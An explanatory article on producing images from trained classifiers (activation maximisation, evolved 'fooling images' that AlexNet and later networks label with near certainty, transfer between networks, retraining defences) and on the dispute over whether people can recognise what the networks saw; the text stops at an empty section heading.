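# Drawings made by image classifiers, and what they show about the features networks share

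## How an image classifier can be made to produce a picture

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and gives a score to each label in a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "school bus". Modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Training sets the adjustable numbers in this arithmetic, called weights, using photographs that people have already labelled.

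Researchers can also use a trained classifier to produce a picture. They choose a label, begin with a blank or random picture, and keep altering it so that the score for that label rises. This is a form of inversion, which means searching for an image that produces a chosen response in a trained network. The most common kind, activation maximisation, searches for an image that makes one label's score, or the response of one unit inside the network, as large as possible. Researchers first used the method to study what a network had learned. Its results since then include abstract patterns that a classifier labels with near certainty, and ink drawings by the artist Tom White that sometimes get the intended label even from networks that weren't used to make them.

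### From pixels to a confidence

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, three per pixel. A convolutional network, the kind of classifier behind most of the early work, passes this grid through a stack of layers. Each convolutional layer slides a small block of weights, called a filter, across the image. At every position it multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them and adds up the products, so the sum is large where the local pattern matches the filter. The layer then sets negative sums to zero, and some layers shrink the result by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The next layer applies its own filters to these maps of sums, which lets it respond to combinations of simpler patterns. *Sensory Optimization* (Evans, 2019) shows inversions of units from one such network. Early units seem to respond to grids, spots and curved lines, and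 units in the middle layers to pointy dog snouts and the tops of screws.

The last layer has one output per label. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) inverts a network in which five convolutional layers (64 filters in the first, 256 in each of the others) feed fully connected layers, the last of which has 1,000 outputs. These match the 1,000 classes in the 2013 recognition contest's version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. That version had 1.2 million training images, and about 120 of its classes are breeds of dog. On held-back photographs, the network's top label was wrong 39.7% of the time, and its top five labels omitted the right one 17.7% of the time, slightly better than the best-known single network of the day.

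Each raw output is a logit, written here as $S_c$ for label $c$. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. A formula called softmax turns the whole set of logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

$P_c$, the classifier's confidence in label $c$, is calculated with a formula and may not match how often the classifier is right.

Softmax confidences depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give confidences of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and so do logits of 12, 11 and 10. Logits of −8, −20 and −20 give the first label a confidence of more than 0.9999. This matters a lot for inversion, because a picture with weak evidence for every label can still be classified with near certainty if one logit is far enough above the rest, and the ImageNet list has no entry for "none of these".

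### The search

An inversion needs a score to raise, a set of pictures to look through, and usually some penalty that makes certain pictures less attractive. In symbols, the search looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in X} \; \big[\, S_c(x) - R(x) \,\big]$$

where $x$ is an image, $X$ is the search space (all pixel grids, say, or all pictures that a limited number of ink strokes can make), and $R(x)$ is the penalty. $R$ might be large for pictures with glaring pixels or a lot of speckle. The weights of the network stay fixed throughout.

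The usual way to climb is by gradient. Training a network already requires a procedure, backpropagation, that works out how much each weight contributes to an error. The same procedure can work out how much the logit would change if any one pixel became slightly brighter. The list of these sensitivities, one per pixel value, is the gradient, and a single backward pass through the network delivers all of it. The search then moves every pixel a little in its favourable direction and starts again. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, write the step as

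$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} - \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial R}{\partial x}$$

with $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ setting how far to move for the score and for the penalty. The search stops at a target score or after a set number of steps. It finds a peak, though perhaps not the highest one.

Random trial can also produce a picture, and it needs only the classifier's scores, not access to its weights. The method changes the picture at random, keeps the change if the score goes up, and otherwise discards it. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used an elaborate version of this in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. In their simplest set-up, every pixel value began as noise and had a 10% chance of a small random change in each generation, and that chance halved every 1,000 generations. Their algorithm also kept the best picture so far for each of the 1,000 labels,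 so a mutated copy of the best "starfish" could replace the best "baseball" if it scored higher for that label. Most random changes don't raise the score, so the method needs thousands of generations where a gradient search may need a few hundred steps. However, it also works on pictures that come from a process with no usable gradient.

There is a wrinkle about which number to push. It seems natural to maximise the confidence, but Simonyan and colleagues maximised the logit. Confidence in a label can rise because the other labels' logits fall, and they wanted the search to concentrate on the class in question. They tried confidence too and found the pictures less striking. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues suggests a more mundane cause. The gradient of the confidence is

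$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x} = P_c\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} - \sum_j P_j \frac{\partial S_j}{\partial x}\right)$$

and the factor $P_c$ out front is tiny at the start. With a thousand labels roughly level, it is about 0.001, so the search barely moves. Taking the logarithm of the confidence removes the factor, and that works well in practice. Maximising the logit has a cost of its own: a picture that raises "hartebeest" tends to raise "impala" as well, since the two antelopes look alike, and nothing in the objective stops the wrong one from finishing ahead.

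### A classifier with four pixels

A made-up classifier small enough to do by hand shows where all this leads. It has two labels, "target" and "other". Its pictures have four pixels, $a$ and $b$ in the top row and $c$ and $d$ in the bottom row, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The logit for "target" is

$$S = 3a - 3b + 3c - 3d$$

and the logit for "other" is always 0, so softmax reduces to $1/(1+e^{-S})$. The classifier responds to a left column that is brighter than the right one.

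A uniform grey image, with every pixel at 0.5, has a logit of 0 and a confidence of 0.50. Suppose a typical real member of the class is (0.7, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5). Its left column is somewhat brighter than its right, its logit is 1.2, and its confidence is 0.77.

This gradient search starts from grey. Raising the brightness of $a$ or $c$ by one unit adds 3 to the logit, and raising $b$ or $d$ by one unit subtracts 3, so the gradient is (3, −3, 3, −3). With a step size of 0.05, each pixel changes by 0.15 per step. After one step the picture is (0.65, 0.35, 0.65, 0.35) and the confidence is 0.86, already higher than for the typical member. On the fourth step the pixels reach the limits of black and white, and the search ends at (1, 0, 1, 0).

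| Image | Logit | Confidence | Distance from the typical member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Typical member (0.7, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5) | 1.2 | 0.77 | 0 |
| After one step (0.65, 0.35, 0.65, 0.35) | 1.8 | 0.86 | 0.17 |
| End of search (1, 0, 1, 0) | 6 | 0.998 | 0.81 |

Random trial reaches the same corner more slowly. It might brighten $a$ to 0.6, which raises the confidence from 0.50 to 0.57, and keep the change. Then it might brighten $b$ to 0.7, which lowers the confidence to 0.43, and undo that change.

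The last column of the table gives the straight-line distance between each image and the typical member, treating the four pixel values as coordinates. The first gradient step moved the image closer to the typical member. Every later step moved it further away, even as the classifier's confidence kept rising. A blank grey square is closer to the typical member than the final image is. A synthetic image can therefore score higher than real ones without resembling them more closely.

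A penalty changes which picture scores best. If $R$ is 10 times the summed squared difference between the pixels and grey, the best picture is (0.65, 0.35, 0.65, 0.35), with a confidence of 0.86. At that point, the gain from adding contrast equals the increase in the penalty. The result is less extreme and happens to look more like the class. But a badly chosen penalty can remove the evidence of what the classifier responds to. This classifier responds only to contrast between neighbouring pixels, so if $R$ penalises differences between neighbours at any rate above 3 per unit, a completely flat picture scores best. On its own, that picture would show only that the penalty was too strong for this classifier.

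Unlike this classifier, real networks are nonlinear, so their gradients change from step to step. Close to any given image, though, a linear formula approximates the network's logit, and Simonyan and colleagues use that approximation to find the pixels that matter most in a photograph. Real networks, like this one, are also trained to tell classes apart, which they can do without being able to draw them. Evans points out that stripes are enough to separate zebras from horses. In their 2014 paper, Nguyen and colleagues offered a geometric version of this idea as their leading hypothesis. A classifier divides the space of all possible images into regions, one per label, and the region for a label may be vastly larger than the part that training photographs occupy. An image deep inside the region, far from the border with any other class, can get a very high confidence while being far from any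 photograph. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with 150,528 numbers to adjust, leaves much more room for this than an image of four pixels.

### Penalties and the first pictures

The first pictures of this sort came from networks trained without labels, not from classifiers. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, named activation maximisation and tried it on units inside networks that had learned from handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and from natural-image patches of 12 by 12. They began with random pixels and followed the gradient. Instead of using a penalty, they restricted the search space by rescaling the picture after every step so that its norm (the square root of its summed squared pixel values) matched the average for the training examples. Without such a limit, a search can often raise a unit's response just by increasing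 the contrast.

Some third-layer units trained on digits produced shapes like pseudo-digits, and some units trained on natural patches produced corners. Erhan and his co-authors were surprised that most of their nine random starts arrived at roughly the same pattern. This consistency did not hold when they moved to patches of 20 by 20 pixels, and the researchers suspected that the method had worked only because the earlier images were so simple.

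Four years later Simonyan and colleagues applied the technique to an ImageNet classifier. Their penalty was $\lambda \lVert x \rVert_2^2$, the sum of the squared pixel values times a constant, and they started from the average training image, which becomes zero when the average is subtracted from every image. The pictures showed pieces of the right objects, such as dog faces, fox ears and cup handles, scattered and repeated over a murky background. The paper did not report how confident the network was in them. Nguyen and colleagues did report confidence when they repeated the procedure with small changes in 2014. They maximised the confidence and stopped at 99.99%, and the results were mostly unrecognisable. Adding a penalty made the pictures more recognisable but slightly lowered the confidence, the same trade-off as in the four-pixel example.

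Much of the later work went into better penalties. One of the most common, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so discourages speckle. Blurring the picture slightly at each step has a similar effect. Randomly shifting, rotating or rescaling the picture before each step means that only patterns robust to these changes keep a high score. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several of these methods and produced clearer images than any earlier version had. These methods are still used. *SALVE* (2025), a method for inspecting and editing features inside networks, penalises large pixel values and total variation, and applies random shifts, scaling and rotation at every step.

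The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues interprets these penalties as assumptions about which images are probable. For an image $x$ to be both probable as an image and likely to carry label $c$, the logarithm of the joint probability, $\log p(c \mid x) + \log p(x)$, should be high. The classifier supplies the first term, and the penalty, with its sign reversed, stands in for the second. Searching with no penalty therefore amounts to assuming that television static is as plausible a picture as a holiday photograph. Penalising squared pixel values amounts to assuming that images cluster in a bell curve around the average image. That is a very crude assumption about photographs, and total variation is only a little better, since both penalties concern single pixels or close neighbours.

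Many inversions repeat parts of an object. A search for "bell pepper" tends to produce several shiny green segments scattered across the frame instead of one pepper. The classifier may detect shiny green skin without having any representation of a whole pepper. The survey suggests that the search method could also be the cause, because when a search adjusts pixels one by one, adding another patch of green skin is an easy way to raise the score, while arranging a single coherent pepper is hard. The picture alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

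### Searching through a learned generator

One response was to give the search a painter to work with. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, took a generator, a second network that turns a short code into a picture. Its training had taught it to rebuild ImageNet photographs from the activity they cause in a late layer of CaffeNet, a close copy of a well-known ImageNet classifier, and to make the results hard to tell from real photographs. The code has 4,096 numbers. The search then adjusts the code and leaves the pixels to the generator:

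$$y^* = \arg\max_{y} \; \big[\, S_c(G(y)) - \lambda \lVert y \rVert \,\big]$$

Here $G(y)$ is the picture the generator makes from the code $y$. The penalty is small ($\lambda = 0.005$), and the method clips each number in the code to the range that real photographs produce. The gradient runs back from the classifier's logit through the picture to the code. The images look almost like photographs, with plausible colours and often a single centred object.

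The realism of these pictures might come from the generator rather than the classifier. The 2016 paper tests this with three new classifiers, each trained on 2,000 classes, half of them ordinary and half with altered images. For one classifier, the researchers cut the images into quarters and shuffled them; for another, they swapped the colour channels; and for the third, they blurred the images. They then inverted all three classifiers with the same generator, which had never been adapted to such images. Labels trained on shuffled images gave shuffled objects, those trained on swapped colours gave swapped colours, and those trained on blurred images gave washed-out pictures. So the generator can produce quite unnatural pictures when the classifier's labels correspond to such images.

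That is good evidence that the classifier controls the broad features of the picture. It is weaker evidence about any particular detail, since a generator trained on photographs may fill in details that make little difference to the classifier. The same paper gives two more reasons for caution. The pictures got worse as the classifier's design moved away from CaffeNet, so a poor picture may reflect a mismatch with the generator. The authors also chose the settings that gave the best-looking images, having found no correlation between how strongly a unit responded and how recognisable its picture was. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) count the uncertainty over what comes from the generator as a key drawback of the whole approach.

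One method adjusts a picture until the spread of activations it causes in several layers matches the spread caused by real photographs of the class. It uses no generator and does not maximise the class score. A picture with fifty dog ears would cause far too many high activations in the parts of the network that respond to ears, so matching the spread removes the repetition. On newer and larger networks, where older methods still produce repetitive patterns, this method's pictures are much easier to interpret. This is expected, because real photographs of the class directly guide the search. The pictures probably give a good idea of what photographs of a class have in common inside a network, but don't reliably show which images the network would score highest.

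Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, got coherent pictures from image-text models by changing only how the image was represented. These models are trained to give matching images and captions similar internal codes, and they searched for an image that matched a caption. Adjusting pixels directly gave noise. Using random shifts, added noise and a combination of several models gave a little structure. They got a coherent picture when they represented the image as a sum of layers at many resolutions, from a single block of colour up to the full 224 by 224 grid, and adjusted all the layers at once. The comparison consists of three example images, so it illustrates the effect without measuring it. Others have since used the same method. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) applies it with a plain grey starting image and layers from 8 by 8 upwards.

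This scheme can still produce any picture, because the finest layer alone can hold any pattern of static, but it changes the direction of each step. A coarse layer combines the gradients of all the pixels it covers, so gradients that agree across a wide area add up, and those that alternate from pixel to pixel cancel. The search therefore finds large shapes first if the model responds to them. The four-pixel classifier does not. Brightening all its pixels equally leaves the logit unchanged, so the coarse layer never changes and the search still reaches (1, 0, 1, 0) through the finest layer.

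## Evolved images that AlexNet labelled with near certainty

In the evolutionary experiments of *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen and colleagues did not use the penalties or generators that steer a search towards pictures people can recognise. They hoped that recognisable pictures would turn up anyway, but most of the results were static or abstract patterns. AlexNet, which had shown in the 2012 ImageNet contest how far deep learning could outdo older methods, gave many of these pictures a familiar label with more than 99% confidence. Nguyen and colleagues called them fooling images. A fooling image is one that a classifier labels with high confidence as an object, although nobody made the image to depict that object for people.

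Fooling images differ from the better-known adversarial examples, which are usually real photographs with changes too small for people to notice. One such change had led a network to label a lion a library. In *Adversarial Examples*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) would count the lion as a false negative, because the network misses an object that is there. They count a fooling image as a false positive, because the network detects an object that isn't there.

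### One champion for every label

The search used a method called MAP-Elites. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) explains it with robots. The user picks some features, such as height and weight, and divides all possible robots into cells, such as tall and heavy or tall and light. The algorithm starts with some random robots. It then repeatedly picks a cell, makes an altered copy of the robot there, and measures the copy's speed, height and weight. The copy takes over the cell that matches its height and weight if that cell is empty or holds a slower robot. Otherwise the algorithm discards the copy.

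For the fooling images, each label was a cell, and the classifier's confidence replaced speed as the score. A picture gets a confidence for every label, so it competes for all 1,000 cells at once, unlike a robot, whose one height and one weight place it in a single cell. An altered copy of the best "starfish" can therefore become the best "baseball" even if its starfish score has fallen, in which case a search for starfish alone would discard it.

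Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better results for each cell than separate searches did. The fooling images don't seem to depend on this advantage, though. Nguyen and colleagues report that searching for one label at a time made no difference to their results, but they don't show the data.

### Two ways to store a picture

The search used two encodings, or ways of storing a picture so that the algorithm can alter it. The direct encoding stores each pixel separately. An ImageNet picture of 256 by 256 pixels, with a hue, saturation and brightness for each pixel, takes 196,608 numbers, and each number can change without affecting the rest.

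The indirect encoding stores a picture as a compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN. This is a small network that takes the position of one pixel, $(x, y)$, and returns its colour. Running it once for every position paints the whole picture. A made-up CPPN for a grey picture might calculate

$$\text{brightness}(x, y) = e^{-x^2} + \sin(10y)$$

with $x$ and $y$ running from −1 to 1. The first term is 0.78 at both $x = -0.5$ and $x = 0.5$, so the left half of the picture mirrors the right. The sine rises and falls about three times from top to bottom, which gives horizontal bands. If a mutation changes the 10 to 20, the number of bands doubles. That single change alters almost every pixel and still leaves an orderly picture, whereas a single change under the direct encoding alters one pixel.

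The search evolved a population of small CPPNs, which began with no units between input and output. Evolution then added units and adjusted the connections, the weights and each unit's function (sine, Gaussian, sigmoid or linear), so simple patterns came before complicated ones. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) points out that one CPPN makes only one image, unlike a modern image generator.

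CPPNs can produce pictures that both people and AlexNet recognise, so there was good reason to expect recognisable results from them. Visitors to the website PicBreeder had already bred CPPN images by choosing the ones they liked as parents of the next generation, and had named the objects they ended up with. When the researchers showed some of these images to AlexNet, its top label was often related to the name.

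### The confidence scores

The first experiments used handwritten digits and LeNet, a small network that misread 0.94% of the test digits. Within 50 generations, every run of the pixel search had produced, for each of the ten digits, static that LeNet labelled as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. CPPN patterns reached 99.99% after only a few generations.

High confidence was harder to reach on ImageNet. The researchers used the copy of AlexNet supplied with the software package Caffe, which got its top label wrong on 42.6% of test photographs. They averaged its confidence over ten crops of each picture, some of them mirrored, so that a picture couldn't score highly by working in only one exact position. After 20,000 generations, the pixel search had a median confidence of 21.59% across the 1,000 labels, though it reached 99% for 45 of them. The CPPN search had a median of 88.11%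 after 5,000 generations.

The *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015) compares this with AlexNet's confidence on 50,000 real photographs. Its median confidence on the photographs was 60.3% overall, 86.7% when the label was right and 33.7% when it was wrong. AlexNet was therefore about as confident about a typical CPPN pattern as about a typical photograph it classified correctly. The comparison somewhat favours the patterns, because each was the best result of a long search and nobody selected the photographs for high confidence.

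Dogs and cats were an exception, as AlexNet's confidence was low for most of their labels. The authors offer two explanations. ImageNet has many photographs of dogs and cats, so the network may have learned these classes more thoroughly and be harder to fool. Or the cause may be softmax, since a picture that raises the logit for "Japanese spaniel" probably raises the logit for "Blenheim spaniel" too, and neither can then reach high confidence. In that case, the low scores would depend partly on how the labels divide animals into classes. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

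The abstract describes the images as "completely unrecognizable to humans", which was the researchers' own judgement, as the paper includes no test with people. They thought that nobody would name the objects unprompted, but that many of the labels began to make sense once you knew them. Some of the evolved pictures they showed do resemble their labels, including a chain-link fence, a bagel, a strawberry and a monarch butterfly. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) later found that people could pick out the network's label more often than chance. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) found that agreement between people and the network was weak overall and varied widely between images. The researchers who evolved the images also entered a selection in a juried student art exhibition at the University of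 Wyoming, and the judges accepted it and gave it an award.

### Enough to tell one class from another

The evolved "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. The "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the search only has to produce features that distinguish a class from the other classes, and can leave out the rest of what typical members have. The digits fit this conclusion too. Patterns that LeNet labelled as 1 tended to have vertical bars, and those it labelled as 2 tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half.

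Different labels also produced very different pictures, although the search could have produced 1,000 nearly identical images, since tiny changes can switch a photograph's label. Only closely related labels shared a design, such as three kinds of lizard or three kinds of small fluffy dog. A second run found another design for the same lizards, so more than one design can get a high score for the same class.

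Many of the CPPN pictures repeat one element. CPPNs tend to produce repetition whatever the goal, so the researchers removed some of the copies by hand to test their effect on AlexNet. In many images its confidence fell, but only slightly. The researchers infer that such networks learn small and medium-sized features and not the overall structure of objects. They argue that a network that had learned overall structure should be less confident in a picture with far too many buttons or pairs of fox ears.

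I would be more cautious about the last step if the only evidence were this test.

Removing copies of a repeated part shows that AlexNet adds up evidence from the copies, but it doesn't show how much their arrangement matters. Moving the copies around while keeping their number fixed would test that more directly.

The paper's leading hypothesis was the geometric one, that the region for a label extends far beyond the photographs in it. The paper suggested that a model that also estimated how probable a picture is could lower its confidence when labelling improbable ones, but no such model then worked well at ImageNet's scale. Clune later told Nautilus that he didn't know of anyone who understood very well why the networks are fooled.

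### Testing the images on other networks

If a pattern exploits a quirk of one network, a second network should give it some other label. The researchers therefore tested evolved CPPN images on held-out networks, meaning networks that had played no part in making them. Some pairs of networks had the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Another pair had different designs: AlexNet and GoogLeNet, a more accurate network trained on the same photographs. The supplement gives these rates of transfer, counting an image when both networks put the same label first:

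| Networks compared | Same top label | Same top label, both at least 99% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Two LeNets with different starting weights | 46.0% | 27.3% |
| Two AlexNets with different starting weights | 64.4% | 6.1% |
| Images evolved on GoogLeNet, tested on AlexNet | 20.7% | not reported |
| Images evolved on AlexNet, tested on GoogLeNet | 17.3% | not reported |

With 1,000 labels, random guessing would match about 0.1% of the time, so even the lowest ImageNet rate is far above chance. But over a third of the images failed to transfer between two AlexNets, and about four in five failed to transfer between AlexNet and GoogLeNet. Images kept their label much more often than they kept near-certain confidence. Of the ImageNet images that kept their label between AlexNets with different starting weights, 96.6% got higher confidence from the network that had guided the search. So most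 of the images that transferred seem to contain something both networks respond to, but also to be partly tuned to the original network.

The networks' similarity is hard to judge from these rates. The supplement gives no comparable rate for photographs, on which AlexNet and GoogLeNet also disagree fairly often. The ImageNet networks were all trained on the same photographs, so a shared response could come from regularities in that collection.

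The researchers also used an ensemble of three networks, guiding the search by the average confidence of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet. After 4,000 generations, 231 of the 1,000 labels had an image with an average confidence of at least 90%, which requires at least 70% from each network. The supplement doesn't report how a fourth network labelled these images.

In an interview for NVIDIA's *Harnessing the Caffe Framework for Deep Visualization*, the researchers share an anecdote about a colleague who pointed a phone's image-recognition app at fooling images on a laptop screen. The app made the same kind of mistake. The researchers took this as evidence that the images work across angles, lighting and networks, but they give no count of successes and failures.

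### Retraining with a class for fooling images

The researchers also tried adding the "none of these" label that the classifiers lacked. They put CPPN images from the search in a new class, trained a new network on the enlarged dataset, and ran the search again on that network.

This did not work for digits. The new class began with 6,000 images, about as many as each digit had, and the next search still reached a median confidence of 97.42%. The researchers repeated the process until they had 15 networks, adding 1,000 new fooling images each time. The median dropped to 72.52% for the fourth network but was 99.15% for the fifteenth, even though fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set by then.

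The same approach helped a lot on ImageNet. The researchers added 9,000 fooling images, about seven times the number in an ordinary class, because a smaller number had not prevented fooling. The network's median confidence in newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, while its error rate on ordinary photographs stayed at 42.6%.

This network had probably learned to spot the style of CPPN images. When the researchers gave it 70 recognisable pictures from PicBreeder, it put 45 of them in the fooling class, although it had never seen pictures like them. The authors suggest that CPPN images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits, which would explain why retraining worked with photographs but not with digits. The drawback is that the defence rejects some pictures that people can recognise. The experiment also covered only one round of retraining and only CPPN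 images, so it doesn't show how the network would respond to static. In the NVIDIA interview the authors said that none of their defences had worked, which understates their own ImageNet result.

### Newer networks and longer searches

Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated both searches on AlexNet and two later networks. ResNet-50 is a much deeper convolutional network, and ViT-B/16 is a transformer that cuts the image into patches and compares them with one another. They ran each search at its original length, then gave both the same larger limit of 50,000 tries per label. They also added a simpler search of their own, SPOOF, which tries random changes to a black image, one colour value of one pixel at a time. The table gives the median confidence for each search.

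| Search | Tries per label | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN patterns | 2,000 | 90.81% | 51.62% | 79.48% |
| CPPN patterns | 50,000 | 99.15% | 81.82% | 92.41% |
| Separate pixels | 8,000 | 25.89% | 28.67% | 95.08% |
| Separate pixels | 50,000 | 99.91% | 79.51% | 99.49% |
| SPOOF | 50,000 | 96.85% | 98.02% | 99.61% |

The shorter AlexNet runs come close to the 2014 figures. In the longer runs, static does as well as patterns, so static scored low in 2014 mostly because the search was too short. Symmetry and repetition make high-confidence images quicker to find, but they aren't necessary. People can see orange and blue in the starfish pattern and red stitching in the baseball pattern, but static fools the network with few such visible features, so these two examples can only partly explain fooling in general. The network may be responding to regularities that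 people overlook.

SPOOF's images are even emptier. On ResNet-50, it changed only 1.25% of the pixels and left the rest black. AlexNet's mean confidence in SPOOF's images was 75.42%, well below the median, because the search found no high-confidence images for some labels.

The transformer was the easiest of the three to fool with static, and ResNet-50 was generally the hardest to fool with the 2014 methods, so newer designs were not always harder to fool. All three are old by 2026 standards, and the experiment doesn't show how the latest networks would do.

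Gupta and colleagues also retrained each network with a fooling class, using 10,000 training images, and found much less benefit than the 2014 ImageNet experiment had. CPPN patterns still reached a median of 83.97% on AlexNet, and on ResNet-50 their median rose to 60.05%. Retraining clearly helped only against static on ResNet-50, where the median fell from 79.51% to 2.60%. SPOOF, with three times as many tries, got above 97% on every network. But Gupta and colleagues retrained only the final layer, which can reweight the features from earlier layers but can't change them. Nguyen and colleagues had trained the whole network, so the newer result doesn't contradict the drop to 11.7%.

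Fooling images also exist for models without a fixed list of labels. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) made one for CLIP, an image-text model that scores how well a caption fits a picture. They started from random pixels and used a gradient search to make one image that CLIP matched to the titles of ten famous paintings. CLIP gave the real paintings scores between 0.27 and 0.33 for their own titles, and gave the synthetic image at least 0.54 for each of the ten.

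## Whether people can tell what the networks saw

Nguyen and colleagues' phrase "completely unrecognizable to humans" could mean several things, depending on what people are asked to do. In free naming, a person says what a picture shows without any hints. In a forced choice, the person picks one label from a list, so the picture only has to fit that label better than the others. Seeing a likeness after being told the label requires even less resemblance. Someone might see nothing in particular in a cloud, choose "dog" over "teapot" if made to pick, and see the dog clearly once a friend points it out.

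Nearly all the evidence on the evolved images comes from forced-choice experiments, most of it from two papers that draw opposite conclusions from similar numbers. Zhou and Firestone argue that people can often work out which label the network gave an image. Dujmović and colleagues reanalysed Zhou and Firestone's data, ran five more experiments, and argue that people mostly make educated guesses from colour and simple shapes.

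### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. They told participants about a machine that labels pictures, sometimes in surprising ways, and asked them to guess its labels. Each of the eight experiments used a new group of people. Seven had 200 participants each and the last had 400. The researchers excluded anyone who quit early or whose median response took less than a second.

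In the first experiment, participants saw 48 CPPN patterns that AlexNet had labelled as familiar objects. Each pattern came with two labels, AlexNet's and one chosen at random from those of the other 47 patterns. Participants picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They preferred the random label for only three patterns.

A random alternative makes this test easy, because people can rule out "pinwheel" by colour when AlexNet labels a golden blob "bagel". The second experiment therefore used AlexNet's second-ranked label as the alternative, which for the golden blob was "pretzel". Participants still favoured AlexNet's top label, but less strongly, at 62% on average. Zhou and Firestone took this as evidence that people pick up on more than superficial similarities.

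In the third experiment, participants saw all 48 labels at once. One group guessed the machine's answer, while the other heard nothing about a machine and answered the question "What is this?" from the same list. Both groups matched AlexNet on about 10% of the images, compared with about 2% expected by chance. In the group that guessed the machine's answer, AlexNet's label was among the five most popular choices for 63% of the images, compared with 10.4% expected by chance. The similar results between groups suggest that participants didn't need to reason about machines to reach AlexNet's label, though those asked "What is this?" still had to choose from the list.

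The remaining experiments used other kinds of image. The table gives the results of all eight experiments. Zhou and Firestone reported the share of participants above chance, and Dujmović and colleagues calculated the mean agreement from Zhou and Firestone's public data.

| Images and task | Participants above chance | Mean agreement | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN patterns, network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
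| CPPN patterns, network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| CPPN patterns, 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| CPPN patterns, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static, eight pictures to match to a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits, nine other digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with an altered corner, two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
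| 3D objects with an altered surface, two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

### Why 90% and 10% are both right

The two "percentage" columns look incompatible in the rows with 48 labels. They differ because one counts people and the other counts answers.

With 48 images and 48 labels, a person who guesses should match the network once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as above chance, along with half of those who had exactly one. This method counted someone who matched the network on two images the same as someone who matched it on all 48.

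Dujmović and colleagues asked how blindfolded participants would do on this measure. The probability of exactly $k$ matches from pure guessing is

$$P(k) = \binom{48}{k}\left(\frac{1}{48}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{47}{48}\right)^{48-k}$$

This gives 36.4% of people no matches, 37.2% one match, and 26.4% two or more. Adding half of the people with one match to those with at least two gives 45%, so nearly half of a group of people guessing at random would count as agreeing with the network.

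The measure is also close to its maximum even when agreement is low. If everyone had a 10% chance of matching the network on each image, about 98% would count as above chance, and a group that matched on half the images would score hardly any higher. The real groups scored 88% and 90%, which suggests that some participants did little better than guessing. None of the 335 people in the two groups matched AlexNet on as many as half the images.

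Firestone reviewed the second paper, and the journal eLife published his comments with the answers from Dujmović and colleagues. These comments are the nearest thing to a reply from his side. He compares the dispute to a trial of a diet that somebody has called totally ineffective. A researcher could measure how much weight the group lost on average, or count how many people lost any weight. If 95% of dieters lose some weight, the diet isn't totally ineffective, even if they lose very little. He and Zhou wanted to test the claim that the images were totally unrecognisable, and a count of people was enough for that. He adds that a result of 88% is more impressive against a baseline of 45% than against one of 50%.

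This defence works for the narrow claim that people do better than guessing. Both measures show this in all eight experiments, and Dujmović and colleagues accept it. They also dropped the phrase "statistically unsound" from their paper after the reviewers objected. But Zhou and Firestone had also written of "surprisingly universal agreement with the machine's choices", and a count of people above chance can't support that, because it shows that the effect is widespread but not that it is large.

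Firestone also objects that his critics concentrated on the hardest test, the 48-label task. He and Zhou had designed it to be demanding, and people often answered within a few seconds, too quickly to have read all the labels. Dujmović and colleagues say they chose that task because it comes closest to what a network does, which is pick from a long list. Both points seem fair, so the 10% figure probably understates how well the labels fit, while the 74% figure is weak evidence of how well they fit compared with anything but a random label.

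A low rate of agreement with the network that produced the images doesn't by itself separate people from networks, because a second network can also disagree with the first. GoogLeNet gave the same label as AlexNet to fewer than one in five of the images evolved on AlexNet. This figure isn't directly comparable with the one for people, because GoogLeNet chose from 1,000 labels and people from 48, and the sets of images differed.

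### Labels that share a colour or a curve

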